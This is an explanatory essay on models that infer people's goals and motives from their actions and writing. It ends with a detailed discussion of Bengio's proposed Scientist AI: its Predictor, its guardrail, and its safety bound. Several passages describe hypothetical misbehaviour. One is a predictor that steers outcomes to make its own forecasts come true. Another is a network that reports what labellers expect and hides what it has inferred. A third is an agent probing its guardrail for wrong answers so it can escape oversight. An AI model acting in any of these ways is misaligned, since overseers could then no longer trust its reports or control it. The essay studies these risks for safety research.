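Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, instead modelled a person who thinks a few steps ahead, acts, and then thinks again. The number of positions she considers each time is random, with moderate amounts of planning more likely than very short or very long searches. The search itself is also noisy, so she sometimes explores a poor option. Their procedure, sequential inverse plan search, works as follows:

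1. It starts with many guesses, each pairing a possible goal with the beginning of a plan.
2. After each observed action, it extends a guessed plan only if that plan has run out or no longer fits the situation.
3. It gives more weight to guesses that predicted what happened and less to the others.
4. When a few guesses hold most of the weight, it drops the unlikely ones and copies the likely ones. It can also bring back a discarded goal that has become plausible again.

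The probability of a goal is its share of the total weight. Because the person in the model plans only a little at a time, the observer can do the same. In the gem game, the procedure took about three seconds to start, whereas a standard method that calculated the value of actions across the whole maze took nearly an hour.

In a pilot study, eight people judged the player's goal at various points along ten routes, six of which involved mistakes. The procedure's probabilities correlated at 0.89 with the average human judgment, compared with 0.51 for a random-slip model. This shows that the procedure infers goals somewhat as people do, but not how often it is right. A better test of accuracy used 30 routes from each of five real players. Three quarters of the way through a route, the procedure ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the gem game, which had three possible goals, and 73%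 of the time in a game where players used blocks to spell one of five words.

Alanqary and colleagues also modeled slips of the hand and temporary confusion about the goal, such as spelling "pear" as "paer". Their model's inferences had a correlation of 0.87 with the judgments of 18 people who observed the gem game, although it did slightly worse than simpler models on routes that contained only slips. A researcher has to describe each kind of human error before it can improve the model, and a wrong description can lead the model to infer the wrong goal.

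### Adding words to actions

People who want help usually say something as well. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, built an assistant called CLIPS that combines both kinds of evidence. It models the person as someone who plans for the whole team. She picks a goal, works out what she and the assistant should each do, starts on her own part, and may mention a few of the planned actions aloud. The chance that she takes a particular action falls with its expected cost:

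P(action) ∝ exp(−β × expected cost).

With β = 1, an action that leaves four steps to go is about seven times as likely as one that leaves six.

CLIPS uses a language model, an ordinary text predictor, to link plans to words. CLIPS first turns the planned actions into a short formal command, such as "hand over key 1, which is blue". The language model then gives the probability that somebody with this command in mind would say "Can you pass me the blue key?" This is the third step in Andreas's account of writing, from intention to utterance. The language model supplies knowledge of how people phrase requests, while their reasons for making them come from the hand-built part of CLIPS.

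An invented example shows how the evidence combines. A person wants one of four gems, each equally likely. Her steps have probability 0.6 if she wants the red or blue gem and 0.2 if she wants the green or yellow one. Her request has probability 0.5 if she wants the red or green gem and 0.1 otherwise. The probability that she wants the red gem is 38% given her steps alone, 42% given her request alone, and 63% given both.

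If the assistant has stood still so far and treats this as part of the person's plan, it will infer that her goal needs no help. To avoid this mistake, CLIPS counts only her actions and words as evidence. It then chooses the action with the lowest expected effort across all the goals she might have. When a player asked for a red door to be unlocked and there were two, CLIPS chose the one that led to both of the gems she might want.

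The researchers wrote 55 test problems, 30 in a version of the gem game and 25 in a simulated household. In one household problem, a person lays three plates and asks for "the forks and knives", leaving the assistant to work out how many. The table gives the average probability that each method assigned to the true goal.

| Method | Gem game | Household |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 74% | 63% |
| Same model, words only | 55% | 37% |
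| Same model, actions only | 31% | 25% |
| Human observers | 67% | not tested |
| GPT-4V | 29% | not tested |

In the gem game, the other automated methods whose plan lengths were measured produced plans 26 to 68% longer than those from CLIPS. The test's design partly explains this success, because the simulated person CLIPS helped followed the kind of joint plan that CLIPS assumes. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, received only one picture of each problem and the written rules, and newer models would probably do much better. The comparison with words alone and actions alone is more informative because everything else stays the same.

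CLIPS also checks every possible goal, which works for four gems or a dozen household tasks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that this stops working when there are many possible goals, plans and commands. The motives behind ordinary writing are far more varied than the goals in these tests.

### When the listener expects a lesson

A rational speech act listener and CLIPS both assume that the speaker is trying to be informative, so their inferences can be wrong when she isn't. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares two assumptions a robot could make about a person it is watching. A literal person just pursues her goal, while a pedagogic person chooses actions that will show the robot what the goal is.

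Suppose a robot has to find out whether walking on the grass is allowed, and starts at 50%. If it is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, whereas a teaching person always takes the grass to make the point. The robot sees her take the pavement. If it assumes that she is literal, the chance that grass is allowed falls to

(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/3.

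If the robot assumes she is teaching, the chance falls to zero. When that assumption is wrong, the robot becomes certain of something she never meant to convey.

Milli and Dragan proved that when a person and a robot share the same payoff, mistaking a literal person for a teacher is at least as bad as mistaking a teacher for a literal person. A literal person gets the best results from a robot that takes her literally, so a robot that expects teaching does no better with her. The literal robot, in turn, does at least as well with a teacher as with a literal person, because the proof assumes that a teacher helps it at least as much.

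They then used data from 60 people who had moved around a grid of coloured tiles, some of which made them lose points. Some participants were only playing, while others knew that a learner would watch them and earn points from what it learned. The robots had to infer which colours lost points. Even with the people who were trying to teach, the literal robot did slightly better than the one that expected teaching, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. This was partly because only 70% of these people fitted the teaching model better than the literal one. But in simulations, the robot that expected teaching was still 90% accurate with this mixture, so the people must also have differed from the model in ways nobody had identified.

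The obvious remedy is a better model of people. Milli and Dragan tried one that mixed the two kinds of behaviour and predicted the teachers' actions far better, but the robot's inferences did not improve. They explain why this can happen with a small proof. Recast as restaurant reviews, it involves three sincere and six paid reviews:

| | "Decent" | "Excellent" | "Unmissable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere reviews | 2 | 1 | 0 |
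| Paid reviews | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Model A: chance that a paid reviewer writes this | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Model B: chance that a paid reviewer writes this | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Models A and B both describe sincere reviewers correctly. A also describes paid reviewers perfectly, while B reverses their habits, so A predicts the reviews better. Both models assume that half of all reviewers are paid. For an "excellent" review, A gives a 50% probability that the reviewer was paid, and B gives 67%. Two of the three "excellent" reviews were paid for, so B's estimate is closer to the truth. The probability of classifying all three correctly is 0.125 for A and 0.148 for B.

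B predicts reviews better because its mistakes about what paid reviewers write and how common they are cancel out. A model that was right about both would do at least as well as B at predicting reviews and at inferring why people wrote them. But every model of people has some errors, and when two models are imperfect, the one that better predicts what people write may be worse at inferring why they wrote it.

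### Training on inferred thoughts

None of the methods so far could handle a large part of the web. In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) replaced the list of possible mental states with a hidden variable that can be any passage of ordinary language. They see a finished text as a compressed record of the thinking that produced it, and argue that a language model would learn more from each page if it first wrote that thinking out.

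They call the observed text X and the latent thought Z. The joint model gives the probability of a thought and a text together, p(Z, X) = p(Z) × p(X | Z). The inference model, q(Z | X), proposes thoughts for a given text. Training alternates between them:

1. A stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, reads a few sentences together with what came before, and writes the missing background knowledge and reasoning. This provides a starting set of thoughts.
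2. A single network trains on these pairs in both orders. When the thought comes first, it learns the joint model. When the text comes first, it learns the inference model.
3. For each passage in the next body of text, the network proposes several thoughts, normally four, and gives each the weight w = p(Z, X) / q(Z | X).
4. It picks one with probability proportional to its weight, trains on the result, and returns to step 3.

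The numerator is larger for thoughts that are simple and make the text likely. Dividing by the denominator corrects for thoughts that the inference model proposes too often. In the original restaurant town, the correct probability that someone who wrote "excellent" was paid is 36%. Suppose the inference model proposes "the owner paid me" only 10% of the time and "I liked it" 90% of the time. If the joint model's values are correct, the weights are 0.18 / 0.1 = 1.8 for "the owner paid me" and 0.32 / 0.9 ≈ 0.36 for "I liked it". If the inference model draws four thoughts and one is picked with probability proportional to its weight, the result is "the owner paid me" about 23% of the time. With more draws, this approaches 36%.

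In principle, the loop can find an unwelcome explanation, but the 0.18 and 0.32 came from somebody who knew the town. In the actual method, the network learns its joint model from GPT-4o-mini's thoughts and later from its own. The weights therefore make the inference consistent with what the network has learned about thoughts, which may or may not be true of writers.

Ruan and colleagues tested whether inferred thoughts help at all by further training a small language model, with 1.1 billion parameters, on 480 million tokens of mathematical web pages. Each version of the model had the same training budget of 8 billion tokens. GPT-4o-mini wrote all the thoughts in this test. The table shows the percentage of problems each version solved on MATH, a set of competition problems, and GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

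| Training text | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| The original pages, repeated | 5.7 | 5.8 |
| 8 billion tokens of new pages, no repeats | 11.2 | 13.3 |
| Paraphrases with added reasoning steps | 19.4 | 21.1 |
| Original pages with inferred thoughts | 25.4 | 33.6 |
| The same thoughts, mixed with unrelated passages | 22.4 | 20.2 |

The rise from 5.7 to 25.4 overstates the benefit of inferring thoughts, because the lower figure comes from a model that read the same pages about 16 times. Training on paraphrases, which GPT-4o-mini also wrote, gave 19.4, so the fairest measure of the benefit is the gap between 19.4 and 25.4. In the last row, the thoughts were separated from the passages they were supposed to explain. Most of the gain on MATH remained, but the GSM8K score fell slightly below that of the paraphrases.

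The loop also worked without further use of GPT-4o-mini. Scores on MATH rose over three rounds and beat those of a model trained on the original pages with the same amount of computation. Drawing more thoughts per passage, up to the maximum of eight tested, produced better models, which is evidence that the weighting helps. Scores on GSM8K fell over successive rounds when the model was given only a few worked examples before the test, but not when it had trained on similar problems. The researchers suspect that training on so much mathematics had made the model worse at ordinary language.

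### Other ways to add thinking

Later methods differ in whose thinking they try to write down. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Augmented Pre-Training*, asked an existing model to simulate an expert analysing each document, and placed the analysis after the document. The added thinking therefore belongs to an imagined reader, and because it follows the document, it can't help a model predict what the writer wrote. Even so, a model with 8 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 100 billion tokens, scored 21.8% on MATH with the added thinking and 9.1% without it. The researchers estimate that the method reaches the same performance with a third as many training tokens.

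RLP, or reinforcement learning pre-training, has the network write a thought before it sees the next token. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, reward the thought by how much it improves the prediction:

reward = log p(next token | text so far, thought) − log p(next token | text so far).

If a thought raises the probability of "chocolate" after "I really like" from 0.05 to 0.5, the reward is log 10, or about 2.3. The 0.05 comes from a slightly older average of the same network, which predicts without a thought, so the method requires no stronger model and no answer key. Training with this reward raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's average score on maths and science tests from 30.3 to 36.0, while ordinary training on the same text raised it to 30.9. The advantage remained when ordinary training used as much computation, and therefore 35 times as much text. A 12-billion-parameter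 model's score rose from 42.8 to 61.3, but after both versions went through the same post-training, the lead narrowed to 68.1 against 65.3.

*REER-PT* (Que, Shi and colleagues, 2026) adds thoughts only where they seem necessary. It looks for sentences that are hard for a language model to predict but that a reader could infer from the preceding text. Another model then writes an explanatory note, revises it part by part, and keeps the revisions that make the following text easier to predict. The system discards the final note if it doesn't help, and rejects any note that simply gives away what comes next.

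Adding the notes expanded 23 billion tokens of text to 42 billion. Que and colleagues combined each version with the same 500 billion tokens of other text and trained a 680-million-parameter model on each mixture. The notes raised scores on all eleven tests of knowledge and reasoning, by up to 2.07 percentage points, but lowered scores on all three programming tests, by up to 2.65 points. The model apparently learned to mix explanations into its programs because some notes appeared in the middle of computer code. These results are modest, since only one small model was trained per condition.

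The system skips anything that the earlier text doesn't support, such as an arbitrary name or date, because no note could honestly explain it. It will often skip a writer's concealed motive for the same reason.

*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) moves further from the writer's own thinking. One of its methods inserts reasoning into the training text and uses a judge model to make that reasoning more useful. Another has a stronger model rewrite the next stretch of a document to be safer or better, and rewards the network for continuations that the judge ranks highly, even above the original. This may well produce a better assistant, but learning what a person should have written doesn't by itself teach the network why they wrote something else.

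### Useful thoughts and true ones

These experiments are good evidence that written-out reasoning helps a network learn from text, but much weaker evidence that it is the writer's own reasoning. The researchers measured prediction and performance on tests, mostly of mathematics and science. None of them checked inferred thoughts against a record of what the writers had been thinking, and Ruan and colleagues used thoughts generated by GPT-4o-mini as a stand-in for human ones.

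In one of Ruan and colleagues' examples, a web page in clumsy English tells readers to centre their data before applying principal component analysis, a statistical technique. The inferred thought is a tidy paragraph on how uncentred data would distort the variances. A student learns more from the page with that paragraph than without it. But the page's writer may have copied the advice from a textbook without understanding it, and the inferred thought doesn't include why they wrote the page or for whom.

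In mathematics, it hardly matters whether an inferred explanation matches what the writer was thinking. A correct derivation explains why a step is valid whoever wrote it, and a network that learns the derivation can use it elsewhere. The match does matter for motives, because "the food was wonderful" and "the owner paid me" can both make a glowing review easy to predict. A network that always inferred the first might predict such reviews very well and still be wrong about the motive behind every paid one.

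Ruan and colleagues' weights do favour thoughts that are simple and predict the text, and scientists prefer explanations with the same properties. If the text is varied enough, a false explanation should eventually predict something badly. This works best when a single explanation has to account for a lot of evidence. In Ruan and colleagues' method, each thought has to fit only a few sentences and the short context before them, which they acknowledge makes the thoughts shortsighted. The method doesn't require the thoughts inferred for one review to agree with those inferred for the same person's other reviews, which contain the evidence of payment.

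The success of Wang and colleagues' method is another reason for caution. Its thoughts come from an imagined reader and follow the text, so they can't be hidden causes of it, but training on them also greatly improved mathematical performance. The simplest explanation for much of the gain in both cases is that the networks were trained on many more worked examples of careful reasoning. Thoughts written by a stronger model can also pass on that model's knowledge. These explanations are incomplete, since RLP improved performance without a stronger model and pairing thoughts with the right passages mattered on GSM8K, but neither result requires the thoughts to be the writer's own.

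A direct test would need texts with a record of what caused them. Writers could think aloud as they worked, or researchers could use reviews from people who later admitted to taking money. If the weighting in step 3 raised the probability of the recorded thought as well as the text, that would be evidence of inference about the writer.

### What each approach costs

| Method | What researchers specify by hand | Scale | What a person can inspect |
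|---|---|---|---|
| Rational speech acts | Possible situations and remarks, and what speakers aim for | Usually small sets of situations and remarks | Every probability in the calculation |
| Inverse planning | Possible goals, the rules of the environment, and how people plan | Between 3 and 20 goals in the tests by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues in 2020 | The probability of each goal, and the plans behind it |
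| Training on inferred thoughts | A prompt, and sometimes a rule for choosing among thoughts | Up to 100 billion training tokens | A readable passage, which may not be what the writer thought |

The hand-built assumptions are a burden, but they make errors possible to find. If CLIPS misjudges a goal, a researcher can check whether its assumed level of cooperation was too high or the goal was missing from its list. An inferred thought written in fluent prose is easier to read than a table of probabilities, and therefore easier to believe, but it doesn't include the probability that it is wrong. Ruan and colleagues' weights compare alternatives, but only the few that the network happened to generate.

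Although they differ in scale, sequential inverse plan search and Ruan and colleagues' loop both propose explanations, weight them by how well they fit, and keep the better ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that in a system like CLIPS, language models could propose the hypotheses and a Bayesian procedure could weight them, so nobody would have to list every possible goal in advance. The Explainer, a component of Bengio and colleagues' proposed Scientist AI, has a related role. To infer hidden motives, such a system would also have to carry its hypotheses about a person from one text to the next.

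## Can an AI be trained to explain what people say instead of imitating it?

Scientist AI, a design that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues set out in 2026, would keep track of its hypotheses about a person by stating each one in ordinary language. For example, "The owner pays this reviewer" would be one statement with one probability, and everything the reviewer wrote would be evidence for or against it. Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a pioneer of modern AI, founded the nonprofit LawZero in 2025 to build the system.

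The core of the design is a neural network called the Predictor. It would estimate the probability that a statement is true, whereas a language model estimates which words come next. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of asking whether it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 and getting a probability of 0.05.

The target is a Bayesian posterior:

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ).

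Here y is the statement, x is any context supplied with it, Dₙ is a fixed set of n training records, and P₀ is the prior. The prior covers an enormous range of causal models, each a program that specifies what influences what, and it favours shorter programs. Nobody could calculate this posterior exactly, so the Predictor, Q, learns to approximate it.

### From text to records

Before training, software would rewrite every source as one of two kinds of record. Direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven theorems would become statements of fact. Everything else would become a communication act, a record that a particular person or organisation said something at a particular time and place. Such a record is true if they said it, even if what they said is false. For example, "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'" can be true, although "Hello!" is neither true nor false. Bengio (2025),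 in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, classed both tweets and the claims in scientific papers as communication acts, because either may be wrong.

The system then learns by explaining the records:

1. When a record says that someone asserted X, the system has to include "X is true" among the possible causes.
2. A second network, the Explainer, proposes other statements that might account for the record, such as "the author copied X from an older book".
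3. The Predictor gives each of these statements a probability and uses them to predict the record. Training then adjusts the Predictor to bring its probabilities closer to the posterior.
4. When a user asks a question later, the Predictor can answer at once, or it can average its answer over several sets of statements from the Explainer and show them to the user.

Unlike the thoughts that Ruan and colleagues trained on, each proposed cause comes with a probability that it is true. But the only cause that must be included is the truth of the claim. The writer's beliefs and intentions are included only if the Explainer proposes them, and Bengio and colleagues describe its training only in outline. They class intentions, thoughts and beliefs as unobservable, so the system could only estimate their probability.

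### One popular falsehood

Many people have written that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. In Scientist AI's data, each of their texts would become a record such as "A travel guide stated in 1995: the Great Wall is visible from the Moon". The system then has to assess whether the claim is true, and the Explainer might generate the hypothesis that the writers copied one another.

Suppose each of these two statements starts with a probability of 50%, independently of the other, so the four combinations in the table are equally likely. The other numbers are also invented.

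| The claim | The writers | Chance of so many similar texts | Chance of the texts and the measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Checked it | 0.10 | 0.0001 |
| True | Copied it | 0.80 | 0.0008 |
| False | Checked it | 0.01 | 0.0090 |
| False | Copied it | 0.80 | 0.7200 |
| Total | | 1.71 | 0.7299 |

The texts alone hardly change the probability that the claim is true, which becomes 0.90 / 1.71, or 53%, but they raise the probability of copying to 94%. The last column adds three facts: the Wall is less than about 10 metres wide, the Moon is about 384,000 kilometres away, and human eyesight has a known limit. At that distance the Wall is roughly 10,000 times too narrow to see. If such measurements have a probability of 0.001 when the claim is true and 0.9 when it is false, the probability that the claim is true falls to about 0.1%.

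The Predictor could then assign a high probability to the next travel guide repeating the claim and a very low probability to the claim being true. Bengio and colleagues point out that it could still be used to predict text, because anyone could recover the probability of a next word by asking how likely a passage is to continue with any ending that starts with that word. A question about the Wall itself, however, would return an estimate of what is true rather than a prediction of what people would write.

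### Why the designers expect honesty

Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor honest, even if its answers are wrong, as long as those answers depend only on the prior, the data and the kinds of model it can represent, and not on the effects they would have.

Developers of current assistants reward replies that people approve of, so training favours replies for their effect on the reader. Bengio and colleagues think this adds to a problem that begins earlier, when a network learns human drives by imitation. Scientist AI's training would never reward an answer for its effects. LawZero illustrates the danger with a footballer who plays for Brazil and has to predict how the team will do at the World Cup. He can make sure he is right by predicting a loss and then playing badly. A Predictor rewarded for the accuracy of its forecasts after release would have the same opportunity to make them come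 true. Bengio and colleagues therefore train it only on existing records and forbid developers from choosing between saved versions of the network by their performance after release. The Predictor may still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers.

They call this requirement consequence-invariance and express it as a symmetry. If possible futures are reshuffled in a way that leaves the past and the prior probabilities unchanged, training must treat a Predictor and its reshuffled counterpart alike. They prove that such reshuffling does not affect the exact posterior.

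One of their examples shows that the symmetry rules out some kinds of steering but not all. A counter moves one step left or right at a time, and published forecasts influence which way it goes. A Predictor with left-right symmetry cannot steer the counter to +5 from both sides, because it would have to pull equally hard towards −5. It could still steer the counter to 0, which is its own mirror image.

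Some forecasts also make themselves true. If a forecast that a bank will probably fail would start a run on the bank, and a forecast that it will probably survive would prevent one, either could turn out to be accurate, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer one to the other. In this design, ordinary code around the Predictor, called the Scaffold, chooses between them using explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the forecast with less predicted harm. The system as a whole can therefore have goals, but they are supposed to be in the code and not in the network.

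The Scaffold also decides whether to release an answer. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55%, then estimates a 30% chance that giving the user this answer would lead to harm. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1%, answering would multiply the odds of harm by about 42, so the Scaffold would withhold the answer.

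### The safety bound

A Predictor could still be dangerous if it gave low estimates of harm whenever a harmful plan needed them. Bengio and colleagues' main theorem limits the probability that training produces such a Predictor. Designers first choose a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight. A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of that event by more than a chosen amount, compared with never answering any question. At every step of training,

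P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

Setting the network's numbers at random before training could produce many different Predictors. If all of these are sorted into narrow bands by loss, which here measures how far each one is from the posterior, R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band. C_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies the dangerous share within a band. If R_shell is one in a billion and C_bad is 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. If C_bad is a billion, the bound is 1 and gives no protection.

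The proof is that the dangerous share of each band after training is, by definition, at most C_bad × R_shell, so the average over all bands can't be higher. The hard part is showing that C_bad and R_shell are small.

The board game Go shows why both matter. Bengio estimates that a player needs about 100 good moves in a row to win, and that about one move in 100 is good enough, so someone playing at random would win with probability 10⁻²⁰⁰. Go programs win anyway, because training rewards them for winning. In the theorem's terms, R_shell is tiny but C_bad is enormous. Bengio and colleagues argue that C_bad should stay small for Scientist AI because nothing in its training rewards harm or anything that leads to it. Training could then favour dangerous Predictors only by accident, for example if they were easier for the training algorithm to reach.

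Their example for R_shell is a Predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. To seriously harm 100 users, it might have to approve 100 bad replies to each. If one Predictor in 100 would make any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that would make all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

Bengio and colleagues call this figure illustrative and say that the theorem does not assume independence. But the figure is so small because it treats the judgments as independent, which is a poor assumption when one network makes all 10,000. If the network underrates the harm of emotional dependence, it will make the same mistake thousands of times. They acknowledge a version of this problem, which is that their argument for a small R_shell can fail if the errors that matter for harm correspond to changes to the network that hardly affect its loss.

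The theorem also measures danger by the harm the posterior predicts, which may differ from the harm that would actually occur. If nothing in the training data indicates that emotional dependence is harmful, the posterior will underestimate that harm, and a Predictor that matches the posterior won't qualify as dangerous under the theorem.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The exact posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved within the mathematical model |
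| The probability of a dangerous Predictor is at most C_bad × R_shell | Proved, if a finite C_bad exists |
| C_bad and R_shell are small | Supported by informal arguments and a further theorem with its own assumptions |
| The Predictor approaches the posterior with enough computation | Assumed |
| The exact posterior would be safe behind the guardrail | Assumed |
| Statements in the factual format keep their intended meaning | Assumed, with informal arguments |

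Nobody can calculate C_bad or R_shell directly. Researchers could refute a claim that R_shell is small by finding many dangerous Predictors in a narrow band, but failing to find any wouldn't show that it is true. A network with random weights will almost never have a low loss, so sampling such networks would reveal little about the bands that a useful Predictor would occupy. Bengio and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from statistical physics for estimating how common rare states are.

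A simpler fallback argument doesn't need C_bad or R_shell. If the Predictor converges on the posterior, and the posterior is safe behind the guardrail, the system becomes safe in the limit. This argument doesn't rule out a dangerous stage before then. According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the safety case also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes, or more capable agents that developers build on top of the Predictor.

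### Getting the system to report what it has inferred

A system may work something out and still not report it. In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu called the challenge of getting a system to report what it has worked out "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK.

Suppose a network has inferred from hundreds of reviews that a certain reviewer is paid to write them. Its developers then train it to answer "Is this review sincere?" using labels from people who have read only the review in question. The network could learn to report what it has inferred or to predict what the labeller would say. Both policies give the same answers when the labellers are right, but when a paid review fools them, predicting the labeller scores better. Training could therefore produce a network that calls a review sincere even though it has inferred that the reviewer was paid.

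Scientist AI's two formats let a user ask about a communication act to find out what people would say, or ask directly whether the reviewer took money. Nobody has to supply labels for bribery, because the statement "the owner pays this reviewer" gets its meaning from its words and from the records it helps explain. The network was trained on many other statements containing "owner", "pays" and "reviewer", and Bengio and colleagues expect it to generalise to new combinations, as language models do.

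They also expect training to penalise cover stories. If the Predictor gave bribery a low probability but relied on it to predict the reviewer's next review, its probabilities would be inconsistent, which would raise the loss.

Bengio doesn't claim a full solution. He suggests reading the Predictor's answers as "true", "false" or "unknown", depending on whether the probability is close to 1, close to 0 or in between. The Predictor might answer "unknown" even when it has learned the answer, but people should be able to trust its confident answers. He thinks this is enough for a guardrail, because it can block any action that the Predictor doesn't confidently rate as safe. Even a perfect forecaster would be uncertain about future harm, so the Predictor would judge statements such as "the probability of harm is between 0.90 and 0.95", which are either true or false given the data and the prior.

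Bengio and colleagues support the claim about confidence with a proof that the share of questions on which the Predictor is overconfident falls towards zero as training continues. For a chosen tolerance ρ, the Predictor is overconfident about a statement if it gives a probability above 1 − ρ/2 when the posterior is below 1 − ρ, and likewise at the other end of the scale. If ρ is 0.1, these thresholds are 95% and 90%. However, the proof depends almost entirely on the assumption that the Predictor converges on the posterior for the kinds of question that users will ask.

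Even if the assumption holds, the AI can still give confident wrong answers to rare questions. This matters if the AI is used as a guardrail, because an agent it supervises might search for those questions. Bengio and colleagues leave adversarial questions for future work.

They also leave part of the ELK problem open. The network might contain knowledge it can't express as statements, including a hidden process that produces coherent explanations while distorting the answers that matter for safety. They reply that such a process would have to distort many answers in a coordinated way, which is improbable under the safety bound. This reply is only as strong as the argument that C_bad and R_shell are small.

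When someone at his talk asked which part of the programme might be hardest, Bengio mentioned that the meanings of the latent variables might drift. "X is true" might come to mean "well-informed people would say X", which would recreate the ELK problem inside the factual format. The two readings agree about the Great Wall and almost everything else in the data, but they differ when experts are wrong. For example, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid before researchers identified a bacterium as a major cause.

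Bengio and colleagues argue that a distorted meaning would fit badly with all the measurements, translations and contradictions that involve the same statement. This should work against bizarre meanings, but a meaning based on expert opinion would fit nearly all of that evidence. Bengio also suggests testing whether the statements have the meaning an ordinary language model would give them. That test could easily miss a meaning based on expert opinion, since ordinary language models learn from what people say.

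### Who decides what counts as a fact?

Bengio and colleagues specify what rewriting the data must achieve but give no algorithm for doing it. Their main safeguard is to treat a source as a communication act unless it is clearly a measurement, a computation or a proof. This is sensible because the system will trust any false claim that is treated as a fact, which is worse than only losing information by treating a fact as somebody's claim.

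The boundary between factual statements and communication acts is still unclear. LawZero gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as an example of a factual statement, but that is a conclusion from many studies, not a direct measurement, so by LawZero's rule it should be a communication act. Most measurements also reach a training set because somebody published them, and people sometimes misread instruments or invent results. The system would have very few facts left if it recorded every published measurement as a claim, but it would treat invented results as true if it accepted them all as facts.

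An audience member at Bengio's talk worried that attackers would exploit the boundary by planting falsehoods in the data. Bengio replied that only sources already known to be true would get the factual format. An attacker's post would then be evidence only that somebody had posted it. But this protection depends on the rewriting software working, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the software could still be attacked.

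### Do true explanations win?

Bengio and colleagues assume that, with enough data, the best causal models will usually explain what people say using facts about the world, because such explanations are more compact. If a chemical compound has a certain property, that one fact can explain papers by hundreds of chemists in many countries. A model without the fact would need a separate explanation for each paper. Bengio and colleagues also point out that people's beliefs are generally effects of the state of the world, so facts belong earlier in the causal chain than claims.

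However, facts about society can compress text just as well. "Children learn this from their schoolbooks" is a short explanation for thousands of statements about the Great Wall, and it works whether or not the Wall is visible. This lets a model explain a popular error without accepting it, as it should. But in a field where nobody has checked the accepted view, "experts agree that X" may explain the records as concisely as "X is true", and the posterior should then stay uncertain about X.

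A neural network trained to approximate the posterior might also miss the compact explanation. The network that Vafa and colleagues trained on planetary orbits predicted them almost perfectly without learning Newton's short law of gravitation. Scientist AI would at least have to write its explanations as statements, which researchers could check. Bengio and colleagues present the dominance of facts as an assumption for experiments to test, and they propose inspecting the Explainer's statements to see whether facts play the role they expect.

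### Subjects with few verified facts

The factual format would have plenty of records from mathematics and physics but few about politics, history and private motives. The Predictor might therefore learn to handle "this theorem is true" correctly but, when asked why a minister resigned, fall back on what people usually say.

The reply is that the system must consider "X is true" whenever anyone asserts X, so it would practise using the factual format on every subject. But this practice doesn't ensure that its mistakes are corrected. When a minister says that she resigned to spend time with her family, the system has to estimate the probability that this was her reason, and later records may never show whether the estimate was right. The system can improve the estimate only by how well it fits with other records, such as a leaked letter or her next job.

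If no such records exist, the design can't make up for their absence. In the example of the two restaurant towns, every reviewer writes once, and bribery in one town produces the same reviews as carelessness in the other. Scientist AI could do no better than return the odds its prior gave to bribery. An honest system should report that uncertainty, and Bengio and colleagues want theirs to do so. The prior may therefore often determine the answer to a question about motives. Bengio and colleagues want the prior to be neutral and suggest one that favours short descriptions, but a short description of a motive isn't always the true one.

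### Statements that may be neither true nor false

"Red is the best color" probably expresses a preference, though it is phrased as a claim about the world. Bengio and colleagues would record only that a particular person said it. They would treat moral statements similarly. Philosophers disagree about whether "torture is wrong" can be true or false, but everyone can agree on whether somebody said it. Bengio and colleagues conclude that their method is neutral in this dispute, and they promise accuracy only for statements with a definite truth value.

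That neutrality is hard to maintain at the next step. When someone asserts a claim, the system must consider whether the claim is true. The rewriting software therefore has to classify "torture is wrong" as either a claim or only an expression of disapproval, and neither classification is neutral. The Predictor needs a probability for the sentence only if it is a claim. The designers could let the system be uncertain between the two, but they would have to add that option to the scheme.

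Values also enter through the guardrail, because somebody has to decide which outcomes count as harmful. Bengio and colleagues leave this to people, and Bengio says it should be a social choice, preferably democratic. The harmful event is described in ordinary language, and where the wording is ambiguous, the Predictor should consider several readings so that the guardrail can act cautiously. LawZero says the result would be "neither sycophant nor schemer", but acknowledges that it wouldn't be a saint either. The Predictor could forecast whether an action would violate a moral principle, but nothing in its training would make it follow that principle.

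### Honesty or reliability?

Another objection is that honesty is the wrong concept for a system like this. *Honesty and Its Limits* (Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward, 2026) defines an honest act as one that gives another person good reasons to trust the agent to cooperate. The paper distinguishes trust from reliance with an example from the philosopher Annette Baier. Immanuel Kant's neighbours relied on his regular habits to tell the time, so they might have been disappointed if he had slept in, but he wouldn't have betrayed them.

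On this view, it makes sense to trust only what one can appropriately treat as a person, and persons are agents. Bengio and colleagues design their Predictor not to be an agent. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues conclude that it could be neither honest nor dishonest, and that a safety case can't rest on both preventing agency and ensuring honesty. They recommend describing its reliability instead, as one would a calculator's. Ward is also one of Bengio's co-authors on the safety paper.

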